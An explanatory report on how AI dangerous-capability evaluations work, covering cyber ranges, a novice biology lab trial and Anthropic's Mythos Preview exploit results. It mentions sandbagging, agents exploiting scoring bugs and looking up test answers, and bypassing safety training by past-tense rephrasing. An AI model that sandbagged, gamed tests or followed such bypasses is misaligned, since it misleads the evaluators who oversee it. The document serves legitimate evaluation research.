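# How real-world demonstrations of AI capability affect dangerous-capability evaluation and policy

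## What dangerous-capability tests measure and what a demonstration adds

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or helping someone make a biological weapon. AI developers and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) run these tests before a model's release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge among the abilities to test, along with manipulation, deception, AI research and unconstrained autonomy. Until recently, most of the evidence came from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored the same way for every model. Since 2025, much of it has come from operational demonstrations, which are documented cases of a model achieving a result on a real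 system or in a real setting.

Developers use the results to decide how to release a model. Many have set capability thresholds, which are predefined levels of ability that trigger stronger precautions. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025. Nobody had shown that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon, but testing could not rule it out. Governments want the results too. According to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, US federal agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for benchmarking the most advanced models, and corporate security teams need similar information to judge whether a model is safe to deploy.

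### From question sets to live networks

Much of the evidence concerns computer security. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that someone could use to breach security. An exploit is a working method that turns a vulnerability into a breach. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to those who maintain the software, and an N-day is one already disclosed but not yet patched everywhere. An evaluator can check a model's answer about an N-day against the public description, though the model may have read that description in training, whereas a zero-day has no public description to check against.

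*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) arranges AI tests on a gradient from single questions to long tasks in real settings. Dangerous-capability tests fall into a similar order, with question sets at the bottom. In one study cited in a review by Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI's model o3 did better than 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Anyone who has the questions can test a new model on the day it comes out and compare the scores. But the score does not measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task, such as laboratory work, with the model than without it. Uplift has to be measured separately, because a model's accuracy when it works alone does not reliably predict how well a person does with its help. People also misjudge uplift. In another study from the same review, experienced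 programmers believed that AI was making them more productive when it was slowing them down by 19% on complex coding tasks.

In a capture-the-flag task, the evaluator hides a string of text in a deliberately vulnerable system, and the model has to break in and recover it. A program can check the answer, so every model is scored the same way on the same target. No model could complete any of AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, succeeded on them 73% of the time. How much such a figure means depends on the tasks. Bengio and colleagues mention an AI system that placed in the top 3% of a contest for high school students and then solved none of the challenges in a professional one. AISI also points out that even expert-level tasks test skills in isolation, whereas a real attack chains together dozens of steps across many machines.

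A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which a model can attempt the steps of an attack in sequence rather than separately. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network and takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. Evaluators can reset a range and run it again, so the test is repeatable in principle, but each attempt is long and expensive. Ten attempts at one scenario is also a small sample compared with hundreds of attempts at dozens of puzzles. The range was not fully realistic either, because it had no active defenders or defensive tooling, and nothing happened when the model set off an alert.

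Tests on real software remove some of that artificiality. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, the organisers planted vulnerabilities in real programs. One AI system found 77% of them on its own, along with some that nobody had planted. Only the planted flaws can be scored as a percentage, because nobody knows how many others the programs contain. Finding the unplanted flaws is still the more informative result, because no test author put them there. But they make poor test items for the next model, which may have memorised them once the maintainers have fixed and published them.

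At the top are results in live settings. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, pitted ten security professionals and several AI agents against the computer science networks of a large university, with about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets. An agent here is a model together with a scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and keep track of a long task. The researchers' own scaffold, ARTEMIS, came second overall in its better configuration. It submitted 11 findings in ten hours, of which 9 were valid. The researchers scored each entrant by the sum

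$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (TC_i + W_i),$$

in which $W_i$ runs from 1 for a merely informational finding to 8 for a critical one, and $TC_i$ is the technical complexity of finding and exploiting the flaw, with a deduction where the entrant confirmed a flaw without exploiting it. They concede that judging such work is "inherently subjective". The choice of formula turns out not to matter much for the headline, since ARTEMIS would also have come second on severity alone. Repeatability is a bigger problem. Live users depended on the network, so one researcher watched the agents at all times, ready to stop them, while a member of the IT department monitored the systems. The researchers also worked with the university's staff to patch the flaws that entrants found. Anyone who repeated the exercise would meet a different network.

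### Why scores run both too high and too low

A model's performance before deployment does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be afterwards, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the evaluation gap. One cause is weak construct validity, which means that a test does not measure the intended ability well. On multiple-choice questions, for example, a model can reach the right answer by a shortcut. Even a valid score may not predict how a model behaves in use. In one experiment, models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Testers also cannot foresee everything that users will try. Researchers have bypassed safety training by rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense.

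The review covers evidence published before December 2025, and its examples come from older models. By July 2026, Axios was reporting the same complaint about the newest models, that static tests no longer captured how they behave in realistic environments.

A score can overstate ability because, as Kapoor and colleagues argue, a task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough to train on. Developers now use reinforcement learning to reward models for success on large numbers of automatically checked tasks, which increasingly resemble benchmarks. A model can then do well on a test without gaining the wider ability the test is meant to measure. Contamination, a cruder form of the same problem, occurs when a model's training data contains the test answers or material close to them. According to Bengio and colleagues, most developers do not track or disclose contamination.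 Agents have also looked up answers online during a test and exploited bugs in the scoring.

David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that his company's agents, with additional training and human expertise, passed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. By the end of 2025 the company considered those benchmarks "totally saturated", meaning that the best models score so close to the maximum that the benchmarks no longer separate them. Yet in December 2025 Lin and colleagues put leading models at around 50% or below on several well-known cyber benchmarks. Slater sells AI security testing and Axios printed no scores, so his claim deserves some caution, but both accounts could be true. General-purpose models may have solved about half of the tasks while a specialist team trained its agents to solve the rest within a month. In that case, the scores partly measured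 how much effort a team had put into preparing for the benchmark.

Scores run too low when evaluators put too little into elicitation, which is the effort (tools, budget, prompts, attempts) spent to bring out the best a model can do. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, varied the budget. They measured it in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, an increase from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 percentage points on average. On the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, going from 1 million to 10 million added 11.7. The gains differed widely from model to model, and on two other benchmarks, in software engineering and medicine, the extra budget added only about 0.3 points. So a small budget does not always hide ability. To see whether a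 curve had flattened by the time the budget ran out, the researchers calculated

$$g_{\text{cap}} = \frac{y(\text{cap}) - y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10} 2},$$

where $y$ is the score at a given budget, so that $g_{\text{cap}}$ is the gain to expect from a tenfold increase if the curve keeps its slope. They counted anything under one percentage point as weak growth. On AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks all ten models were still above that line at 50 million tokens. The 73% for Mythos Preview, which AISI obtained with budgets of the same size, is therefore a reading at one level of spending and no ceiling.

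Part of the improvement came from feedback. The protocol allowed up to 999 submissions per attempt, and in one condition the model learned after each submission whether it was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submission added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without it. Which figure is fairer depends on the danger in question, because an attacker usually finds out at once whether an exploit worked, while a novice following a laboratory protocol may not find out for days.

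Other causes of low scores have little to do with skill. Kapoor and colleagues mention CAPTCHAs, rate limits and fragile graphical interfaces, which can stop an agent that could otherwise finish the task. Refusals also lower scores. Two of the scaffolds that Lin and colleagues tried on the university network, Claude Code and MAPTA, refused the task and found nothing, although ARTEMIS used the same underlying models and met no refusals. Evaluators therefore often test a model without the public version's safeguards (its refusals and filters).

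The scaffold alone made a large difference on that network. OpenAI's GPT-5 outscored half of the professionals when it ran in ARTEMIS, two of them in OpenAI's own Codex, and none in a simpler scaffold called CyAgent. On a standard capture-the-flag benchmark, the same model had scored 48.6% in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a gap the researchers attributed to chance. The benchmark results therefore did not predict how much a better scaffold would help on a large network. They also did not predict how models would rank there. In CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 scored lower than GPT-5 on the benchmark but higher on the network, though this may be luck, since each model had only one ranked entry. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, concludes more generally that a capability claim applies only to the configuration tested if it doesn't explain how the capability was elicited.

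The same benchmark score can be too high for one purpose and too low for another. Someone who wants to rely on a model in daily work needs to know how it does on a typical attempt, with messy inputs and no one to help when it gets stuck, and benchmarks tend to overstate this. For misuse, the concern is the best result a determined person could get from the model with money and patience, which an average over low-budget attempts tends to understate. Kapoor and colleagues make this distinction between average and best-case performance the main argument for testing agents on single, long, real tasks. The distinction also explains why operational demonstrations are so influential in debates about danger.

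### What a success proves, and what a failure leaves open

If a developer claims that its model cannot take over a company network, that claim covers every prompt, tool and budget that anyone might try. One verified success therefore refutes it, even if that success was expensive or nobody has repeated it.

That same success gives almost no information about how often the model would succeed again. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten runs on "The Last Ones", which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% (the usual 95% confidence interval). Demonstrations often provide even less information, because the people who run them report the attempt that worked and may leave out how many failed. Kapoor and colleagues recommend publishing the success rate per dollar, or the chance of at least one success in many attempts, next to the best case. The second figure matters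 a great deal for misuse. With a 1% chance per attempt, a hundred independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. That 1% rate could be enough for an attacker who can retry cheaply and unnoticed, but not for one who gets a single attempt before the defenders notice.

A failure is harder to interpret. AISI runs each task five times, and a model that fails a puzzle every time could still have a true success rate as high as 52% under those exact conditions, by the same statistical standard. More runs would narrow the range, but only for that budget and scaffold. When a task has many stages, failing an early one also leaves the later ones untested. Mythos Preview at first failed a second AISI range, which simulates an attack on a plant's industrial control systems. The Decoder reported that it stalled in the ordinary office network and never reached the industrial equipment, so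 the run gave no information about its skill there. The first result was not proof of inability, since within weeks or months a newer checkpoint of the same model became the first to solve both of AISI's ranges from end to end, according to McFadyen and colleagues.

A model might also hold back during a test, which is known as sandbagging. Researchers have fine-tuned models to imitate the ability profile of a weaker model, and Bengio and colleagues report that sandbagging has appeared in experiments. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues formally that evaluators can certify only distinctions they can perceive, so better prompting alone would not close the gap between measured and actual ability. For example, a grader who does not recognise a new kind of attack cannot give credit for it. The worst behaviour an evaluator finds is a lower bound on the worst the model can do, and *The 2026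 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concludes that most AI risk evaluations therefore tend to underestimate the worst case.

A successful demonstration is evidence of capability only if it has been verified. The people working with the model may have contributed more to a striking result on a real system than the headline suggests, and their work is often hard to separate from the model's. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed published tests of agents on long real-world tasks and found that almost every one lacked at least one of four things: a clear statement of the ability under test, a record of human interventions, public logs, or an account of cost alongside capability. Often the only write-up came from the people who had run the experiment. Kapoor and colleagues also warn that a deployment is not automatically an evaluation. For example, Anthropic used its agents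 to look for flaws in the Firefox browser mainly to get those flaws fixed. Such work can still refute a claim that a model lacks an ability, provided that outsiders can confirm what the model found and how much help it had.

### Capability and risk

Even a well-documented success establishes only that the model has a capability. The amount of harm depends on who has access to the model, what they intend, which safeguards limit them and how well the target is defended.

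Access depends partly on price. Some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional tester. The lower price helps a criminal who wants to break into a network as much as a university that wants to check its own. Safeguards also matter because most people use models with refusals and filters in place, so a test with safeguards disabled measures capabilities they cannot readily use. Safeguards give less protection on open-weight models because anyone can download the files, users can remove the safeguards more easily, and the developer cannot recall the model.

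Security tests have left out defences more often than any other factor. AISI's ranges had no defenders, so it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-protected network. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that evaluations include active defenders, since passive, vulnerable ranges may soon be saturated as well. RAND also observed one AI model continue an attack on a system that a different model had already broken into, which saved time and money. A partly repaired network may therefore be at greater risk from a model even if the model's abilities have not changed. Defenders can also use the same skill to lower risk, by finding and patching a flaw before an attacker does. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

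In biology, more steps separate capability from risk, and they are harder to study. An attacker must also get equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures by hand, and experts disagree about how much of a barrier these requirements still are. National security laws and the treaties on biological and chemical weapons limit what researchers may try or publish, so researchers often use harmless proxy tasks, such as culturing low-risk bacteria instead of a dangerous pathogen. Nobody can consent to a real test of a biological weapon the way a university can consent to a real attack on its own network, so the nearest substitute is a trial in which people do laboratory work.

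## A laboratory trial of novices using AI for biology

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of this kind, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Earlier hands-on studies were short or involved no more than ten people. This trial randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, with all known AI tools blocked. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

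Most participants were undergraduates, and about half of all participants came from biological subjects. They had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks: measuring out tiny volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus, and measuring an amount of RNA. Nobody taught them or gave them a protocol, and they had to choose their materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The middle three tasks formed the core sequence, which models how a laboratory rebuilds a virus from its genetic code. Before the trial, the researchers registered completion of all three as the main outcome. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. The AI models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology requests.

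Testing directly whether novices can make a pathogen suitable for a weapon would be unacceptable, because success would create the pathogen and train the people who made it, and even a failed attempt could infect someone. Hong and colleagues therefore used harmless stand-ins. They chose an adeno-associated virus, which does not cause disease and cannot replicate on its own, and kept the tasks separate so that nobody carried out one continuous procedure.

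Some of these choices made the trial easier than making a real weapon. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, writes in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that the stand-in virus is generally simpler to build than influenza. Participants also did not have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials. In other ways the trial was harder than a real attempt might be, because participants had only eight weeks and could not ask anyone for help. A success rate in the trial is therefore not a direct measure of the chance of making a weapon.

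### Nine successes among 153 people

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks (Hong and colleagues; Active Site).

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
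| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| DNA assembly (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

Every interval includes 1, the value for no effect. Cell culture came closest to a clear difference, and the AI group also succeeded at it about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded at cell culture against 62.5% of those without, a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level. But that comparison excludes the people who left early, and the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks. With four independent comparisons, there is nearly a one-in-five chance that at least one would be significant at that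 level by luck.

The researchers also divided the last four tasks into smaller steps. At 21 of the 22 steps they monitored, the AI group had a higher completion rate than the other group. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the same people are counted at every step, and anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones. Still, it suggests that AI helped people get started and get further, even where it did not help them finish.

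### What the trial could have detected

Hong and colleagues had planned for a much larger effect. They expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core sequence. A standard approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

$$n \approx \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2\,[\,p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\,]}{(p_1 - p_0)^2},$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the success rates without and with AI. The two constants set a one-sided test at the 5% level and a power of 90%, which means a 90% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. With the expected rates the formula gives 72, close to the 75 that the researchers planned for. The rate in the internet group turned out to be 6.6%. To detect a doubling from there, the trial would have needed about 350 people in each group.

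The lack of a significant difference does not show that AI had no effect. Five people succeeded in the internet group, so for the difference to be significant, 13 of the 77 people with AI would have had to succeed, a rate about two and a half times as high. The researchers calculated afterwards that if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. For a tripling of the odds, the chance was 73%. The interval for the main outcome ranges from a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate.

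The result does rule out the kind of effect many experts expected. Before it was known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict it for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was a success rate of 12% without AI and 27% with it. If the true rate with AI had been 27%, the chance of seeing four or fewer successes among the 77 participants with AI would have been less than one in a million. The virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%.

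Because there were so few successes, Hong and colleagues fitted a single statistical model to all five tasks. It accounts for differences in task difficulty and participant skill, and uses results on each task to inform the estimates for the others. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35).

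These figures are probably the best short summary of the trial, but the researchers did this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, and it assumes that AI's effects on different laboratory tasks are related. It also leaves roughly a one-in-seven chance that AI made no difference or made things worse. The factor of 1.42 on a typical task describes only laboratory skills, since nobody in the trial built a dangerous virus or came near to doing so.

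### What written biology tests leave out

The result surprised people partly because models were already scoring so well on written tests. In early 2025, o3 beat 94% of the experts on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which tests troubleshooting. The researchers had chosen the trial's models partly for their VCT scores. Developers still use the VCT. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, ranks the Beam model among the best on the 107 of the test's 279 questions that do not require images. But models have not overtaken experts on every written test. On ProtocolQA, which covers laboratory protocols, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored 43.8% in early 2026, against 54% for experts.

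The VCT excludes explicitly hazardous material. A newer test, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, is more relevant to the threat because biosecurity experts chose its pathogens for their potential use in weapons. But it also consists of questions about laboratory work, which a model can answer without anyone doing an experiment.

Novices also do much better on written tests when they have AI. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of questions and coding tasks that included the VCT, access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose about three and a half times. One exception was a set of long-form virology tasks, on which novices scored 0.53 with AI and 0.58 without it, which the researchers treated as no difference. The overall gain was still large and statistically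 significant, unlike in the laboratory trial, where the gain was neither large nor significant.

Part of the gap comes from how people use a model. An expert who writes a test question supplies the right terms and the relevant facts, but a novice at the bench has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, and judge whether the answer makes sense. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training in using AI, yet 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a failing experiment. People who used the models more were not clearly more successful at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, which makes sense for skills that are easier to learn from video than from text. Over the eight weeks, the AI group lost confidence that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced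 that AI would have helped them.

AI agents also struggle to plan experiments when no novice is involved. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave agents the records of real experiments up to each of 20 decision points and asked them what to do next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, two of the strongest models of late 2026, met only about 40% of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted past experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge, but without a hint they often failed to choose the right next step. The scores come from a company's own preprint, with one attempt per task. The criteria also reward agreement with the original laboratory's decisions, which may not have been the only sensible ones. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a set of 100 routine tasks with a similar aim. Existing benchmarks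 often use charts and images that scientists selected for publication, while everyday laboratory data include failed experiments and ambiguous images.

### Unskilled hands or wrong advice

Many people took the trial as evidence that biology depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes only from practice. On that view, written tests exaggerate the danger because they don't measure practical skill, which is the main obstacle. The results for DNA assembly seemed to support this. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials for this task, Hong and colleagues counted 56 who requested the right ones, but only 12 of those 56 produced the required DNA. The other 44 had apparently failed at the lab work.

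In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Many people had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of them right, and had then used the wrong ones. By the new count, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt and another four chose an unsuitable method. Only 29 people had a plan that could have succeeded, so the 12 successes are 41% of 29 rather than 21% of 56. Choosing the pieces is a purely computational problem, where one would expect a model to help, but the models often gave wrong advice.

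This weakens the case for tacit knowledge as the main barrier, at least for that task, but doesn't eliminate it. More than half of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed, and those 29 may already have been more capable than the rest. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, the models of 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. If so, a new trial might find more uplift. But better answers from a model don't guarantee better results in the lab, which are what the trial was meant to measure.

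In the trial, a mid-2025 model that outperformed virologists on a written test did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks. Anyone who relied on the test score alone would have overestimated the danger at that time. But the trial cannot establish an upper limit on the risk from later models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

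The trial also provides little evidence about trained people. A biologist can recognise a wrong answer, ask a better question and carry out the advice, so the same model might help a biologist more than a novice. The evidence so far comes from written exercises. For the 2026 system card (a published safety report) of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had PhD-level biologists write protocols for catastrophic biological scenarios. Those with AI scored 0.64 on average and those with only the internet scored 0.37, though even the best plans were not fully viable. No published trial appears to have measured the effect of AI on experienced biologists in a physical laboratory.

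Anthropic therefore has to judge the danger of its newest models without a comparable laboratory trial. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It also judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, its capability threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Both can be true, since a model could help a capable group considerably without enabling a new kind of weapon. But experts have to judge where the line falls between the two, whereas in computer security an evaluator can often run an exploit and see whether it works.

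### Whether trials can keep up with models

Time and staff are greater obstacles to trials of this kind than money. This one cost $1.9 million, according to a post by one of its co-authors, published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to the same post, the VCT cost an estimated $0.4 million to develop, and an older biology benchmark called LAB-Bench (a different test from Reilly and colleagues' LabBench) cost $2.9 million. The trial took four people more than a year, including designing the tasks, getting ethical approval and recruiting participants. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. The results appeared in February 2026, about six months after the last session, whereas developers usually have days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

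The co-author proposes running a trial about every six months and using benchmarks to test each new model in between. The trials would show how far benchmark scores translate into real help. This schedule works only if a developer can still tighten safeguards after release, which is possible when people use the model through the company's own service but not when its weights are open. Future trials could also measure progress through each step as a main outcome, because so few participants complete the whole sequence that completion rates reveal little unless the groups are much larger.

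So far the trial has changed opinions more visibly than rules. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters for the probability that a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This seems a reasonable response to a surprising but imprecise result about one step toward an attack. METR likewise considers the trial a reason to be somewhat less concerned about mid-2025 models, but advises developers to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because safeguards take months to develop.

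The forecasters also considered a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, and expected about 7% of the AI group to complete the core sequence. If 25% did, compared with 5% of the group without AI, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%. No repeat appears to have been published by November 2026, so the only large laboratory measurement is still of models from the summer of 2025.

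## Claude Mythos Preview and the search for unknown software flaws

In early 2026 Anthropic tested two newer models on computer security by having them search private copies of real programs for flaws. Claude Opus 4.6 was already on sale, and Claude Mythos Preview had not been released. In March Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 could find serious flaws in the Firefox browser but could rarely exploit them. In April it reported that Mythos Preview could do both, and it decided not to offer that model to the public.

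### From old Firefox flaws to new ones

The Firefox work began as an attempt to build a harder benchmark. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that by late 2025 Anthropic's Opus 4.5 was close to solving every task in CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities. The researchers collected past Firefox vulnerabilities as a more difficult set, and Opus 4.6 reproduced a high percentage of them. But some of those flaws might have been in the model's training data, so the researchers did not know how far to trust the result. They then asked the model to find unreported flaws in the current version of Firefox.

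After twenty minutes, Opus 4.6 reported a memory error in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, the code that web pages send to a browser. While three researchers confirmed and filed that report, the model produced 50 more inputs that crashed the program. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, then asked Anthropic to send all its findings in bulk. Over two weeks, in January according to The Hacker News (2026), the model scanned nearly 6,000 files and Anthropic submitted 112 reports. They contained 22 vulnerabilities, of which Mozilla rated 14 high in severity, seven moderate and one low. Those 14 are equal to almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws Mozilla fixed in 2025.

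Anthropic later described all 112 reports as true positives. That is accurate if it means every error was real, but Ben Asher and colleagues acknowledge that some of the reports turned out to be irrelevant to security. A program can confirm a crash automatically, but it takes someone who knows the software to decide whether an attacker could use it.

The researchers also asked Opus 4.6 to write exploits for the flaws it had found. They spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts, and two succeeded. Both worked only in a test version of the browser without its sandbox, the barrier that keeps a malicious web page away from the rest of the computer. Ben Asher and colleagues concluded that the model was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, which gave defenders the advantage. They warned that this gap was unlikely to last very long, and that Anthropic would have to consider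 further safeguards once it closed. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, about a month after their post appeared on 6 March.

### Why Anthropic turned to unknown flaws

By then most of Anthropic's security benchmarks were saturated. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the model's system card, Mythos Preview solved all 35 capture-the-flag tasks in the Cybench benchmark in each of ten trials. CyberGym was less saturated. Mythos Preview scored 0.83 on its 1,507 tasks, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.67. The 0.67 score seems inconsistent with the earlier statement that Opus 4.5, an older model, had nearly solved CyberGym, but the two may be based on different ways of counting repeated attempts.

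Memorization, as well as saturation, prompted the change. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a test built from known vulnerabilities cannot reliably distinguish skill from memory. When the researchers asked Mythos Preview to exploit a set of known Linux flaws, it referred in a few cases to walkthroughs that other people had published. A zero-day avoids this problem because no description of it exists to appear in the training data, so a model that finds one must have worked it out from the code.

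This argument is sound, but it depends on the flaw being new, and Anthropic's researchers may not know that someone else has already found it. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 18 flaws in Anthropic's later disclosures that developers had patched before Anthropic reported them. The model could still have found those independently, particularly if the patches came after its training, but someone has to check the dates in each case before using the flaw as proof against memorization.

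The argument also covers only the flaw, not the method of attack. Carlini and colleagues admit that Mythos Preview used well-understood techniques, and add that most human experts do the same. This matters little for a dangerous-capability evaluation, because an attacker who applies a familiar technique to an unknown flaw can do as much damage as one who invents a new technique.

Most of the flaws in the assessment were memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it. Much critical software is written in languages that allow such errors, and experts have searched that software thoroughly, so the errors that remain are hard to find. Automatic tools can also confirm memory errors almost perfectly. Anthropic had no comparable check for logic flaws, such as a login page that lets in someone without a password. The model reported many of these too, but the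 evidence for them depended much more on human judgement.

### How the search worked

Anthropic put each target program and its source code in a container, an isolated environment with no internet connection. Mythos Preview ran there inside Claude Code, Anthropic's software for letting a model write and run programs. Anthropic gave it one paragraph of instructions, which amounted to a request to find a vulnerability. In a typical run, the model read the code, identified possible flaws, and ran the program to check whether they were real. It then either reported that it had found nothing or wrote a report with a working demonstration of the vulnerability and steps to reproduce it.

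The model first rated every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. The researchers then ran many copies of the model in parallel, starting with the highest-rated files, and asked each copy to concentrate on a different file so that they wouldn't find the same flaw hundreds of times. Another copy read each report and judged whether the flaw was real and important. Anthropic sent the most serious findings to professional security contractors, who validated them before anyone told the software's maintainers.

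Carlini and colleagues state that the model found almost all of the vulnerabilities with no human help after the first prompt. People still chose the targets, built the setup and checked the output, and they did more in some of the most striking results. In several web browsers, the model found the flaws and assembled the first stage of an attack by itself. The researchers then worked with it to make the attacks more severe, and in one case produced a web page that could take control of a visitor's operating system. The browser results are strong evidence of what a skilled team can do with the model, but weaker evidence of what it would do for someone who could not guide it.

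Anthropic's evidence about unskilled users is an anecdote. Some of its engineers, who had no formal security training, asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a complete one the next morning. Carlini and colleagues do not report how many engineers tried this or how many failed, so nobody can calculate uplift the way Hong and colleagues did for biology.

### A large jump in exploitation

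The clearest comparison with the older model, Opus 4.6, came from repeating the Firefox exploit test. Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times, and in another 29 attempts it got partway by gaining control of values in the processor's registers. The system card summary gives the number of attempts as 250, so Mythos Preview's success rate was 72.4%.

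The 181 exploits are successful attempts that used only four distinct bugs, according to the same summary. Opus 4.6 used one. The test browser again lacked its sandbox and other protections. Mozilla had already fixed the flaws in the public version, so the argument from zero-days does not strictly apply here, although the fixes were only weeks old. All this means that 72.4% is not the chance of breaking into an ordinary user's browser, but it does not explain the gap between the models, since both faced the same kind of target.

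Another internal test covers far more software, using about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a programme that looks for crashes by feeding software huge numbers of random inputs. A model gets one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points into these projects. Anthropic grades the worst crash it causes on five tiers, from a basic crash (tier 1) to a complete hijack (tier 5), in which the attacker decides what the program does next. Carlini and colleagues report that the older models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, each caused a single tier 3 crash and nothing higher, though some press reports misstated this result.

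| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym score | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Working Firefox exploits | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 in 250 attempts |
| Crashes at tiers 1 and 2 | about 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Crashes at tiers 3 and 4 | 1 | a handful |
| Complete hijacks (tier 5) | 0 | 10 |

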